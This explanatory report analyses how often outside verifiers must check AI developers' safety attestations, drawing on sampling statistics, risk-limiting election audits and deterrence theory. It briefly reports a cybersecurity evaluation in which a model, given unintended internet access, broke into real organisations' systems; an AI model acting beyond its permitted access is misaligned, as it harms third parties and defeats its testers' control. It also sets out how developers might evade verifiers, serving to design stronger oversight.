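# How Often AI Safety Attestations Must Be Re-verified to Deter Falsification

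## What AI safety attestations are and how they can be re-verified

An AI safety attestation is a signed or published factual claim about safety by an AI developer, for example that it ran a certain test before releasing a model or that a filter against questions about biological weapons is working. Re-verification is an outside check of that claim against the records or systems it describes. The verifier may be a regulator, a hired auditor or a treaty body.

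No verifier can check everything a large developer attests to, and a developer that knows this may be tempted to sign something false. Tax offices, arms inspectors and financial auditors have the same problem, so they check a part, try to keep the other side from guessing which part, and punish the violations they find. Whether this makes honesty the better choice for a developer depends on how much it would gain from a false statement, how likely a check is to expose it, and how much the developer would then lose.

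### What developers attest to, and who relies on it

In formal standards, "attestation" has a narrow meaning. Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), an entry in an international vocabulary of technical terms, defines it as a statement, issued after a review, that something has met specified requirements. The entry distinguishes first-party from third-party attestation. An AI developer's statement about its own model is first-party, and it fits the definition loosely because the developer has often written the requirements too.

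The most familiar attestations report test results. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives typical examples, such as a claim that a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a public test set, or that an outside team found that a model gives no help with weapons of mass destruction above some threshold. Developers also attest to safeguards, to security controls (such as who can reach the files that make up a trained model) and to incidents, including what did not happen in them. Other attestations cover compute use. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), an operator declares that its processors only serve a finished model to users, and a verifier must make sure that they are not also training a hidden one.

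These statements appear in several kinds of document. Some are in system cards, which developers publish alongside a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses numbered claims to argue that its models are unlikely to commit sabotage. Anthropic also lists how it is meeting its voluntary commitments on a separate web page.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names users, policymakers, investors and insurers as the people who need to know whether promised safeguards exist. Insurers need this information to price risk, and a hospital that buys an AI system cannot test the underlying model itself. Regulators also rely on companies' safety statements. The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, but its AI Office still works partly with the providers' own definitions of what is safe, according to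 *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). Lawyers have begun to compare the documents with each other, and *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) warns companies that anyone may now check a required disclosure against what the company told its investors and customers.

### Why outsiders check only a part

Some of the evidence is secret for defensible reasons. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access close to that of an employee. Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted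 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public therefore can't check much of the evidence behind the conclusions and has to trust METR, which is better than having to trust Anthropic.

That is unusually deep access. Brundage and colleagues found that in late 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has. The difference can change a verdict. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research and wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. Evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, supported that conclusion.

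A lack of expertise or money can also limit re-verification. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, a January 2026 paper on training data disclosures, concludes that existing privacy and consumer agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures. A single METR inquiry into an incident at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). This arrangement is awkward because the verifier depends on the company it is investigating. There can also be many records to check. When Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, it had 141,006 test runs to go through.

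Hardware might be able to do the checking. In what engineers already call hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, and a remote computer checks the signature before trusting the machine. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes one common use, in which a network operator wants proof of a device's hardware and software before letting it onto the network. An earlier draft, *Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Thaler, Richardson and colleagues, 2020), describes the evidence as a set of claims about a machine's platform.

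*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) applies the idea to AI, where the developer proves something and the regulator checks it. The manufacturer fuses secret keys into the processor, which starts only with firmware that bears a valid signature and then issues signed reports on its own state. A regulator could use these reports to learn something about a training run without seeing the model. As of April 2026, this was not yet workable for the largest training runs, which use thousands of chips, because the protected mode on AI processors did not yet work across many chips at once. Even a perfect version would cover only some of what developers attest to, because a chip can prove which program ran but not that the test was sensible or that staff reported an incident. From here on, "attestation" on its own means the developer's statement.

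### False, mistaken or out of date

A falsification is an attestation that the developer knows is untrue. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) attributes the motive to a race in which careful development takes time, and to secrecy that makes exaggeration hard to expose. A developer that falsifies also knows where the false records are and will steer a verifier away from them. The verifier therefore has to pick the records unpredictably, and only after the developer has committed to them. The developer can commit by making a sealed record, which is a set of records fixed by cryptographic hashes. These are short fingerprints that no longer match if anyone alters the data, so the developer cannot repair a record undetected once the verifier has picked it.

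Reading the developer's own documents is a much weaker check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they worked only from the company's internal report. Such a review can expose a bad argument but would not detect a forged log. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

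An attestation can be wrong because of an honest error. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons questions did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced 133 million exchanges. The cause was a software setting meant for internal use. Anthropic had published a risk rating of "very low" in February 2026 without considering these platforms. In August it disclosed the gap and corrected the February rating to "low".

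The same setting also switched off the logging that fed Anthropic's review process. A verifier who sampled the review logs would have found nothing wrong, however large the sample, because the logs did not include the unfiltered conversations. Searching the raw transcripts did work. Anthropic had a model read every human turn, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read the 62 that did not, along with 30 others chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

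Test conditions can go wrong in the same way. The 141,006 runs mentioned above come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it had access because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed. In six runs, about one in 23,500, it broke into the systems of real organisations. A spot check of a hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed these runs. Testing the network connection before the runs began would have been a better check, and Anthropic lists this among the measures that could have helped.

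The threat of punishment does little to prevent mistakes a developer does not know it is making. It may make the developer more careful, but it may also discourage the developer from looking for errors if the verifier treats a volunteered correction like a lie. The deterrence calculations therefore apply to falsification, while honest errors call for direct tests of the system and terms that let a company report its own failures without prohibitive penalties. The record alone does not always show whether an error was deliberate, since a wrong entry looks the same whatever its author knew.

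An attestation that was true when signed can also become false later. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Dealing with an outdated attestation doesn't require investigating anyone's motives. The attestation should state the model version and the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when either changes.

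Sometimes the statement is missing. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework under which it would assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, and California law requires it to follow that framework. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a watchdog's complaint that OpenAI had published no tiers for its major releases since then. OpenAI replied that it was confident it was complying. A reader with a list of the promised documents can easily spot such a gap without sampling.

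### Claims too vague to check

An attestation can be re-verified only if it is definite enough to be true or false, and many are not. *From Claim to Check*, Archie Chaudhury's study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examined whether an outsider could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, using only the information released with each claim. Judged on six criteria, about 13 of the 61 claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The usual reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test procedure, and lack of access to the materials used in the evaluation.

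Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and its figure is rough because it covers only 61 claims. Even if those were a random sample of all such claims, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a larger study for the same conference, had a similar result. Mahule graded 412 claims from model descriptions and benchmark reports and found that 38.1% were well supported overall, compared with 26.3% of safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the general pattern as an inversion, in which the claims that matter most are the hardest to reproduce.

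Private access would cure some of these failures. A verifier inside the company can ask for the test procedure and the prompts. Ambiguous wording is another matter, and the reason lies in how deterrence works. The detection probability, the chance that a falsification comes to light, is a product:

detection probability = chance of a check × chance that the check finds the falsification

One example that Vishwarupe and colleagues collected is a statement that a model "poses low risk to critical infrastructure per our evaluation". If nobody has said what "low" means or which evaluation counts, no record can contradict the statement. The second factor is then zero, and so is the product, however often the verifier checks. A larger fine would not deter falsification either, because the developer would never have to pay it.

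If verifiers check only precise claims, a developer with something to hide has a reason to write vaguely. To prevent this, the attestation must name the model version, the test, the number of runs, the pass mark and the location of the records before any sampling begins. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* similarly concludes that lawmakers should not demand disclosures nobody can verify unless they also create the means to verify them.

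### Rates, triggers and sanctions

Once a claim is checkable, the verifier can adjust three things. One is the amount of checking, which depends on two rates that are easy to confuse. The sampling rate is the share of records that the verifier draws within one check. The checking rate is how often checks take place, as a share of attestations or as a number per year. Reading a tenth of the records every year takes the same amount of work as reading all the records of one year in every ten, but the two plans put quite different pressure on a developer. Lying carries some risk every year under the first plan, whereas under the second a developer that knows which year will be checked can lie safely in the other nine.

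A trigger is an event or signal that causes a check outside the normal schedule, such as a new model release, a serious incident or a contradiction between two of the company's documents. Triggers are especially useful for catching outdated attestations, because the change that makes an attestation outdated can also set off the check.

The sanction is everything the developer loses when the verifier catches it falsifying an attestation, including fines, lost sales and lost permission to operate. Up to a point, rare checks with a ruinous sanction may deter falsification as well as frequent checks with a mild one.

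A risk limit is the maximum chance that an audit will confirm a false claim. A verifier who sets it at 5% accepts that a false claim will pass at most one time in twenty. A binding audit policy is a checking rule that the verifier announces and cannot later abandon. It matters because checks cost money, and a verifier who comes to believe that everyone is honest will be tempted to skip them.

In this example, a fictional developer files one attestation a year that its models passed their safety tests. The attestation covers 1,000 records, one for each test run, and ten of the runs failed. By rewriting those ten as passes, the developer could release on schedule and gain $40 million a year, a round number chosen for easy calculation rather than an estimate for any real company. The records are sealed before the verifier arrives, and a check draws 100 of them at random, a sampling rate of 10%.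 In the simplest version, the verifier recognises every false record it draws. The sanction and the checking rate are still undecided, and the verifier might come every year, every second year, or only when something looks wrong. The developer knows all of this except which 100 records the verifier will draw.

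## Sampling statistics and risk-limiting audits

If ten of 1,000 records are false and a verifier checks 100 at random, elementary counting gives the exact chance of finding at least one false record. It is harder to determine what the verifier can conclude about the 900 unchecked records, especially if the sample contains an error that looks innocent. Election officials in the United States handle this problem well with risk-limiting audits, and most of the method carries over to safety attestations.

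### The chance of drawing a false record

It is easiest to start with the chance of missing all ten. On the first draw, 990 of the 1,000 records are genuine. If the verifier draws one of those, 989 of the remaining 999 are genuine, and so on down to 891 of 901 on the hundredth draw. Multiplying the hundred fractions gives 0.347, so the verifier misses every false record about 35% of the time and hits at least one about 65% of the time. For N records, of which n are false, and a sample of m records, the general formula is:

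chance of a hit = 1 − C(N − n, m) / C(N, m)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Statisticians call this a hypergeometric probability.

There is a shortcut. At a sampling rate s of 10%, any one false record has a 90% chance of escaping, so ten of them all escape with a probability of about 0.9 to the tenth power, or 0.349:

chance of a hit ≈ 1 − (1 − s)^n

The shortcut treats the ten escapes as independent. They are slightly dependent because the sample has a fixed size, but the shortcut's answer of 65.1% is close enough to the exact 65.3% for planning.

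*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) tabulates the exact chances for files of several sizes. The middle column below gives the paper's figures for 1,000 records, and the right-hand column follows from the same formula.

| False records among 1,000 | Chance that 100 draws hit at least one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
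| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 5 | 41% | 450 |
| 10 | 65% | 258 |
| 50 | 99.6% | 57 |

Random sampling is therefore good at exposing widespread falsification but nearly useless for catching a single false record, because the chance of drawing that record equals the sampling rate.

The number of records a verifier must draw depends more on the share that are false than on the size of the file. If 1% of the records are false, the verifier needs 258 draws from a file of 1,000 and at most 299 from a larger file. But if the file grows to 100,000 records and still has only ten false ones, the verifier needs about 25,900 draws. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) gives the general rule for spot checks on the files of AI models. To keep the chance of detection fixed, the number of units opened must grow in proportion to the total divided by the number altered.

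A developer will therefore falsify as few records as it can, and how few depends on the wording of the attestation. If a model refused 90% of 1,000 harmful prompts and the developer wants to report 94%, it has to alter 40 records, and a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 99% of the time. If the developer attests that no run escaped its test environment, and one did, it has to alter only one record. A verifier would have needed to sample about 55,400 transcripts for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the six break-ins among Anthropic's 141,006 cybersecurity test runs.

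Repeated checks help if the developer also repeats the falsification. A developer that falsifies ten records each year, and is checked each year with a new random sample of 100, has about a 4% chance of going undetected for three years.

All these figures assume that the verifier recognises every false record it checks. If it recognises each one only half the time, independently, the chance of finding at least one of the ten false records falls from 65% to about 40%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a developer that forges all ten by the same method may fool the verifier with all of them or with none. If those two cases are equally likely, the chance is only about 33%. A larger sample would not help much, because even a verifier who read every record would be fooled half the time. Liu and Tsai found a similar problem in testing for tampering with a model's weights. Above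 a certain amount of tampering, their statistical tests could tell random changes from harmless rounding differences, but they missed a targeted edit. Liu and Tsai recommend recomputing the weight file and comparing it bit for bit.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

Large files nearly always contain some honest errors, so a verifier who finds one bad record in a hundred still has to decide whether the attestation as a whole is true. Election officials have the same problem, because scanners routinely misread a few faint or stray marks and officials still have to determine whether the reported winner really won. One traditional approach is to check a fixed quota. California law, for example, required each county to hand-count the votes in 1% of its precincts. A quota requires the same work after a landslide as after a near tie, although confirming the winner of a near tie takes far more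 evidence.

The amount of work in a risk-limiting audit depends on the evidence. Auditors begin by assuming that the reported result is wrong, then draw ballots at random until the evidence against this assumption is strong enough (Lindeman and Stark, 2012, *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*). If it never is, they count every ballot, and the full count replaces the reported result. The risk limit caps the chance that they stop early on a wrong result, whether a software bug or fraud caused the error. The limit applies only when the reported result is wrong, because the audit cannot spoil a correct one. It is therefore not the overall chance that the final result is wrong, though people sometimes read it that way.

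In the simplest version, auditors look only at the ballots and ignore how the machine read each one. Suppose that the reported winner has 60% of the valid votes and the risk limit is 10%. Lindeman and Stark first subtract a small allowance, here one percentage point, which makes a needless full count less likely. The auditors then proceed as follows:

1. Start a running score at 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random, and put it aside if it shows no valid vote.
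3. Multiply the score by 1.18 (twice 59%) if the vote is for the reported winner, or by 0.82 (twice 41%) if it is for anyone else.
4. Confirm the result and stop if the score is above 9.9.
5. Count all the ballots by hand if the score is below 0.011. Otherwise, draw again.

If the reported winner really had only half the votes, the score would behave like a gambler's money in a fair game, because each ballot would be as likely to multiply it by 0.82 as by 1.18, and the two average out to 1. Mathematicians call such a sequence of scores a martingale. A gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar and cannot borrow has at most a 10% chance of ever holding ten dollars, since a higher chance would make the average payout more than a dollar. So if the reported winner did not win, the score will pass the threshold at most about one time in ten. If the reported winner really is ahead, each ballot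 is more likely to raise the score than lower it, so the score tends to grow.

Fourteen votes in a row for the winner would be enough to stop the audit. On average, the audit takes 120 ballots if the winner's true share is 60%, 480 if it is 55%, and 3,860 if it is 52%. The number of ballots cast hardly affects how many must be checked. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots cast in California in 2008 could have confirmed Barack Obama's win there.

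Stark (2020), in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (SHANGRLA), reduces the audits of many kinds of election to the same test. In a race between Alice and Bob, a ballot for Alice counts as 1, a ballot for Bob as 0, and any other ballot as one half. Alice won if the average over all the ballots is greater than one half, so the auditors try to reject the assumption that it is one half or less. More complicated elections involve several such assumptions, and the audit can stop before a full count only when the auditors have rejected all of them.

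Auditors can use the same risk limit for each statement, however many they test. If any statement is false, the chance of wrongly confirming it is at most the risk limit, so the chance of confirming the whole list can be no higher. This helps with AI attestations, which often bundle many claims. A verifier who tests each of a dozen claims at a 5% risk limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the whole document when any claim is false.

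Auditors may also switch from sampling to a full count at any time. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) points out that anything that makes a full count more likely cannot increase the risk. But if auditors stop before the score reaches the threshold because the sample looks good enough, the audit no longer has a risk limit.

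For AI records, the closest model is a comparison audit. Auditors first check that the machine's readings of individual ballots add up to the published totals, then draw a sample of ballots and compare each reading with the paper. The first step requires no sampling, and for an attestation it would be enough to expose a developer that falsified only the summary and left the records intact. For the second step, with a 10% risk limit and a margin of 5% of all ballots cast, Lindeman and Stark's rule requires 96 ballots if every reading is correct and 124 if the machine overstated the winner's lead by one vote on one ballot. In Merced County, California, in 2011, auditors confirmed two contests by drawing 198 of 7,120 ballots and finding that all 198 matched the machine's readings.

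### Auditing an attestation by betting

Suppose a developer attests that at most 2% of its test records are faulty, meaning the recorded outcome does not match the transcript. The verifier sets a risk limit of 5%. In Stark's scheme, this resembles an election in which "clean" needs 98% of the vote. The verifier tries to reject the hypothesis that fewer than 98% of the records are clean.

The verifier starts with one imaginary dollar. Before each draw, it bets that the next record will be clean, at odds that would be fair if exactly 2% of records were faulty. Once it holds 20 dollars, it confirms the attestation, because in a fair game the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 5%. If the true share of faulty records is higher than 2%, the odds are worse than fair, so the chance is lower.

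The most aggressive bet stakes everything on every draw. Each clean record multiplies the money by 1/0.98, or about 1.0204, so 149 in a row turn one dollar into more than 20. A single faulty record loses all of it, and later clean records can't win it back because the verifier has nothing left to bet. Stark points out the same weakness in one of his own tests, where a single zero makes the whole product zero, and avoids it by adding a small constant to every value. After a fault, the verifier has to read the whole file, because starting again with a new dollar would mean two attempts at 5% each, with a combined risk of almost 10%.

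Betting half as much requires more records but lets the verifier recover from a fault. A clean record multiplies the money by about 1.0102 and a faulty one halves it. The bet is still fair, because 0.98 × 1.0102 + 0.02 × 0.5 comes to 1. The verifier needs 296 clean records if it finds no faults, 364 if it finds one and 432 if it finds two. Each fault therefore requires about 68 more clean records, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for not having to treat every clerical error as a serious failure.

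These counts assume that the file is very large or that the verifier puts each record back before drawing the next. If the verifier doesn't put records back, it learns slightly more from each one, so 132 clean records from a file of 1,000 provide as much confidence as 149 drawn with replacement.

How much the verifier should bet depends on how many honest faults it expects. Half the maximum bet is the best choice when the true fault rate is 1%, but the audit still takes about 960 draws on average. That is nearly as much work as reading all of a 1,000-record file, but under 1% of the work of checking 141,006 test runs. The audit is long because the true fault rate is close to the attested maximum, just as an election audit is long when the race is close. A developer whose fault rate is well below its attested maximum gets a much shorter audit.

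The fictional developer's ten rewritten failures make up 1% of the 1,000 records. That is below this audit's tolerance, so the attestation is literally true and the verifier should confirm it. To guard against ten false records, the attestation would have to allow no more than nine faults. At a 5% risk limit, the verifier would then have to sample 258 records and find them all clean. This is the same number as in the table above, because a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten false records leaves a 5% chance of missing them all.

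A tolerance makes sense for honest errors, but it also lets a dishonest developer forge some records without exceeding the limit. The betting calculation treats both kinds of fault the same way, since a mislabelled record and a forged one each halve the money. The verifier therefore has to investigate each faulty record it draws, and the rules should treat a proven forgery as a violation even when the overall fault rate is within the limit.

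Some attestations should have no tolerance for error. Stark notes that his method works only because one ballot can contain only a limited amount of error. Without that limit, a single extreme value could reverse the result, and ruling that out would take a prohibitively large sample. A test run in which a model attacks a real company comes close to such an extreme value, so sampling is the wrong way to check for such runs.

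### What American elections have learned about cost

Four American states required risk-limiting audits by early 2020, up from none in 2012, according to Stark. Texas held its first in November 2026, and Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, reports that 16 states already use the method. Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public to start the random selection. If the ballots drawn do not support the result strongly enough, counties can examine more, and Texas law ultimately allows a full hand recount. The margin in the Senate race was 12 percentage points. By Lindeman and Stark's figures, a margin that wide should require a sample of only a few hundred ballots.

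Georgia planned 20 such audits for the same election, up from two, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia’s secretary of state touts vote audits ahead of midterms* (2026). Officials hand-counted more than a million ballots and found a 99.98% match, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026).

A count that large may reassure the public, but a much smaller one is often statistically sufficient. Much of the difference depends on whether auditors sample batches or single ballots. When they sample batches, they have to count every ballot in each one, although 100 single ballots drawn at random can provide almost as much information as 100 entire precincts. Stark (2023) calculates that Georgia's 2022 audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, where a method that samples single cards would have needed about 1,300. A presidential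 election in California would require about 26,700 cards if sampled by batch and 70 if sampled by single card. An AI verifier should likewise sample individual test runs from across all of a developer's evaluations, instead of reading three evaluations in full.

Some people remain unconvinced by any sample. Radcliffe quotes the activist Joe Oltmann, who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, as saying that "a dice roll is not an audit" and demanding a full hand count with every chain-of-custody record. The first complaint is wrong because rolling dice prevents anyone from steering the sample. Custody is a real concern, and statisticians share it.

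Elections also differ from attestations in that correcting a wrong election result removes the gain from rigging it. A risk-limiting audit corrects a wrong result through a full count with a probability of at least one minus the risk limit. If a developer has already released a model and sold access to it, it has gained from doing so by the time a full review corrects the record. Correction alone deters falsification less in that case, so a penalty has to make up the difference.

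### Records that matter more than others

Every ballot counts the same, but a misstated $10 million sale matters more than a misstated lunch bill, so financial auditors have long sampled items in proportion to their recorded value. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines this practice with the betting method to estimate what share of a company's reported money is misstated, for example to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

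The auditor plays many betting games at once, one against each possible answer. In the game against "3% is misstated", the money changes after each draw roughly like this:

new money = old money × (1 + bet × (misstatement found − misstatement expected if 3% is right))

The auditor fixes each bet before seeing the item, then scales the misstatement found to correct for large items being more likely to be drawn. Once the money in a game passes 20 dollars, the auditor rules out the answer that game was testing. The audit ends when the range of remaining answers is narrow enough.

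Shekhar and colleagues tested this on simulated accounts whose large transactions averaged between 10 and 1,000 times the size of the small ones. Sampling transactions in proportion to their value required far fewer checks than sampling them with equal probability. The simplest form of equal-probability sampling had to check every transaction. The advantage of sampling by value was greatest when a few large transactions held most of the money and shrank when large transactions were common.

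A verifier of AI records could weight its sample by severity, so that it is much more likely to check a test for help with biological weapons than a test for rudeness. In accounting, the weights come from the company's own books. For safety records, someone has to choose them, and it should not be the developer, which could give its worst records the lowest weights.

Shekhar and colleagues also use an AI system to score each transaction for likely misstatement. Their least cautious option uses the scores to choose which transactions to sample. This saved the most work in simulations where every score was within 10% of the truth, but the guarantee requires a known bound on the scores' error. When the scores' quality is unknown, they keep sampling by transaction value and use the scores only to make the estimate more precise, with a weight that shrinks toward zero if the scores prove worthless.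 The guarantee then holds however bad the scores are. Only this cautious option is safe against a developer that may have studied the scoring model and written forgeries to get low scores.

Lindeman and Stark note that auditors can also add deliberately chosen items to a random sample. A verifier with a tip about one week's test runs can read all of them, as long as it does not count them as random draws.

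### Records missing from the list

A developer that wants to hide ten failed runs can leave them off the list instead of rewriting them. A sealed record does not stop this, because it prevents changes only to what the developer put in. Karamuk and colleagues state that their protocol shows the quality of the listed items, not that the list is complete.

Election auditors work from a similar list, called a ballot manifest, which records how many ballots are in each box. Manifests are sometimes wrong, and *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) describes a way to handle the errors. Suppose the manifest lists 22,371 ballots, but officials know from other sources that voters cast at most 24,000. The auditors draw numbers from 1 to 24,000, and if a number has no matching ballot, they count it as a vote for every losing candidate. Bañuelos and Stark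 prove that this keeps the true risk below the stated limit. Auditors need to make this worst-case assumption only about the missing ballots they draw, not about all 1,629 that may be missing.

The same rule would work for test records. Suppose the developer lists 1,000 runs, but its cloud provider's logs show that it may have started 1,010. The verifier draws numbers from 1 to 1,010 and counts any number above 1,000 as a fault, along with any listed record that the developer fails to produce. Even if all 1,000 listed records are clean, the apparent fault rate is about 1%, and the half-sized bet takes about 940 draws on average instead of 296. With 30 runs unaccounted for, the apparent rate is 2.9%, and the chance that the verifier confirms the 2% attestation is at most 5%. Incomplete records therefore count against the developer, which is the party able to keep them complete.

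The method needs an upper limit on the true total from a source the developer does not control. Without one, Bañuelos and Stark write, their approach is not helpful, "but we doubt any method could be". In elections, the number of registered voters gives a loose limit, and the number of signatures in the poll books gives a tighter one. For AI tests, the limit might come from processor hours, invoices from outside testers or the number of requests a server handled. Such a count could have exposed the gap in the review logs from Anthropic's contractor platforms.

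The list can also be too long. A manifest that lists more ballots than voters cast is a sign of ballot-box stuffing, and Bañuelos and Stark recommend an investigation instead of more statistics. A developer could similarly pad a file of 1,000 records with 1,000 tests that any model would pass, which would halve the share of faulty records without correcting any of them. The attestation therefore has to define which runs belong in the file before the developer carries them out.

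Even with a complete list, an audit is only as reliable as the records it samples. Lindeman and Stark warn that a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater" unless officials first establish, through a separate compliance audit, that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots. Stark adds that the paper record itself may be wrong. Some voting machines print the voter's choices, and in experiments voters rarely checked the printout and rarely noticed errors in it. Auditors can show that the totals match such printouts without learning how people meant to vote. Similarly, a verifier who samples the transcripts of a badly designed safety test may confirm, at a 5% risk limit, only that the developer copied the results correctly.

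## Deterrence theory and the size of the penalty

A verifier who reads 100 of the fictional developer's 1,000 records has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten rewritten failures. Whether that is enough to keep the developer honest depends on what the developer would lose if caught. The usual way to work this out comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to tax. Their model treats hiding income as a risky investment, since the taxpayer pays no tax on hidden income unless an audit finds it, and then pays a higher penalty rate. Declaring income is the safe alternative because the taxpayer knows the tax in advance.

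### When honesty pays

Let G be the developer's gain if the falsification escapes, R the sanction, and p the detection probability. Assume for now that a developer loses the gain when the verifier catches it, as it would if a regulator blocked the release before any sales. Assume also that it cares only about the average outcome. Then:

average payoff from falsifying = (1 − p) × G − p × R

An honest developer gets zero on the same scale. Honesty is therefore at least as good when the payoff from falsifying is zero or less, which happens when:

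p ≥ G / (G + R)

Karamuk and colleagues use this rule to show how large the sanction must be when samples are small. A detection probability of 10% requires a sanction nine times the gain, and a probability of 5% requires one 19 times the gain.

The fictional developer would gain $40 million from falsification. If the sanction is $1 million, the verifier needs a detection probability of 40/41, or 97.6%. A check that finds the fraud 65% of the time falls short even if it is done every year. To reach 97.6%, the verifier would have to read about 310 of the 1,000 records every year instead of 100. If the sanction is $600 million, the required probability is 40/640, or 6.25%, and the verifier needs to apply the 65% check to only about 10% of attestations.

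The table gives the smallest sanction that deters this falsification at several checking rates, assuming the developer cannot predict which attestations the verifier will check.

| Share of attestations checked | Detection probability | Smallest sanction if the developer loses the gain | Smallest sanction if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | $21 million | $61 million |
| 1 in 2 | 33% | $83 million | $123 million |
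| 1 in 10 | 6.5% | $573 million | $613 million |
| 1 in 50 | 1.3% | $3.02 billion | $3.06 billion |

Checks cost money and announcing a higher fine costs almost nothing, so Becker's reasoning favours rare checks and very large fines. He showed that if offenders care only about the average outcome, the authorities can push the probability of conviction arbitrarily close to zero as long as they raise the punishment to match. Most of the later theory is about why this goes wrong.

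In the standard theory, which Polinsky and Shavell survey in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), the ideal fine is the harm divided by the detection probability. A factory then pollutes only when doing so is worth more to it than the damage it causes, and society accepts that pollution. This approach seems poorly suited to forged safety tests. Polinsky and Shavell note that if society gives no weight to the offender's gain, it should aim for stronger, possibly complete, deterrence. The sanction then has to outweigh the gain rather than match the harm, and a regulator can only estimate the gain. If the fictional developer actually stood to gain $80 million, a $600 million sanction would require checks on about 18% of attestations instead of 10%, so it seems wise to calculate with the highest plausible gain.

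### Gains that survive detection

Polinsky and Shavell's basic model assumes that offenders keep what they gained. This often fits AI better, because a developer that released a model months ago has already collected revenue and attracted customers by the time a verifier finds the forgery. The condition for honesty becomes:

p ≥ G / R

If a developer keeps its gain after being caught, the smallest sanction that deters it rises by exactly the amount of that gain, as the table's last two columns show. An extra $40 million hardly matters when the sanction is already $573 million, but it can be decisive when the sanction is small. With a $30 million sanction, a developer that loses its gain is deterred by a detection probability of 57%, which checking nearly every attestation would provide. If it keeps half the gain, the required probability is 80%, which a 100-record check cannot reach. If it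 keeps all of the gain, no amount of checking works, because the developer would still come out $10 million ahead even if the verifier caught it every time.

A regulator with weak fines can therefore achieve a lot by checking before release, or by ordering the developer to give up its profits.

### Small falsifications

In Allingham and Sandmo's model, a taxpayer chooses how much income to hide. A developer may similarly be able to choose how many records to rewrite. Suppose that a developer has ten failures, that rewriting each is worth $4 million, that the verifier draws 100 records every year, and that the sanction is $30 million. Rewriting all ten failures would lose the developer $5.7 million on average, because the verifier would probably find at least one. Rewriting only one would gain it $0.6 million on average, because the verifier has a 90% chance of missing that record. The developer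 would profit on average from rewriting any number from one to four. A sanction of $21 million is enough to deter it from rewriting all ten, but the sanction must be at least $36 million to deter it from rewriting any.

A penalty proportional to the gain, like a penalty rate on undeclared tax, works badly here. It would have to be nine times the gain to deter one false record but only about half the gain to deter ten. A substantial minimum penalty for any proven forgery solves this problem, but it should be lower than the penalty for the worst case. Polinsky and Shavell point out that offenders who are going to break the law anyway have a reason to do less harm only if the expected sanction rises with the harm. A developer who faces the same penalty for altering one record as for inventing an entire test programme has less reason to stop at one record.

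### Attitudes to risk

Few people are indifferent between a certain loss of $40 million and a small chance of losing $600 million. Suppose the fictional developer is worth $1 billion and values money logarithmically, so halving its wealth is equally bad however rich it is. A 4.1% detection probability is then enough to deter falsification, instead of 6.25%, and the verifier can check about 6% of attestations instead of 10%.

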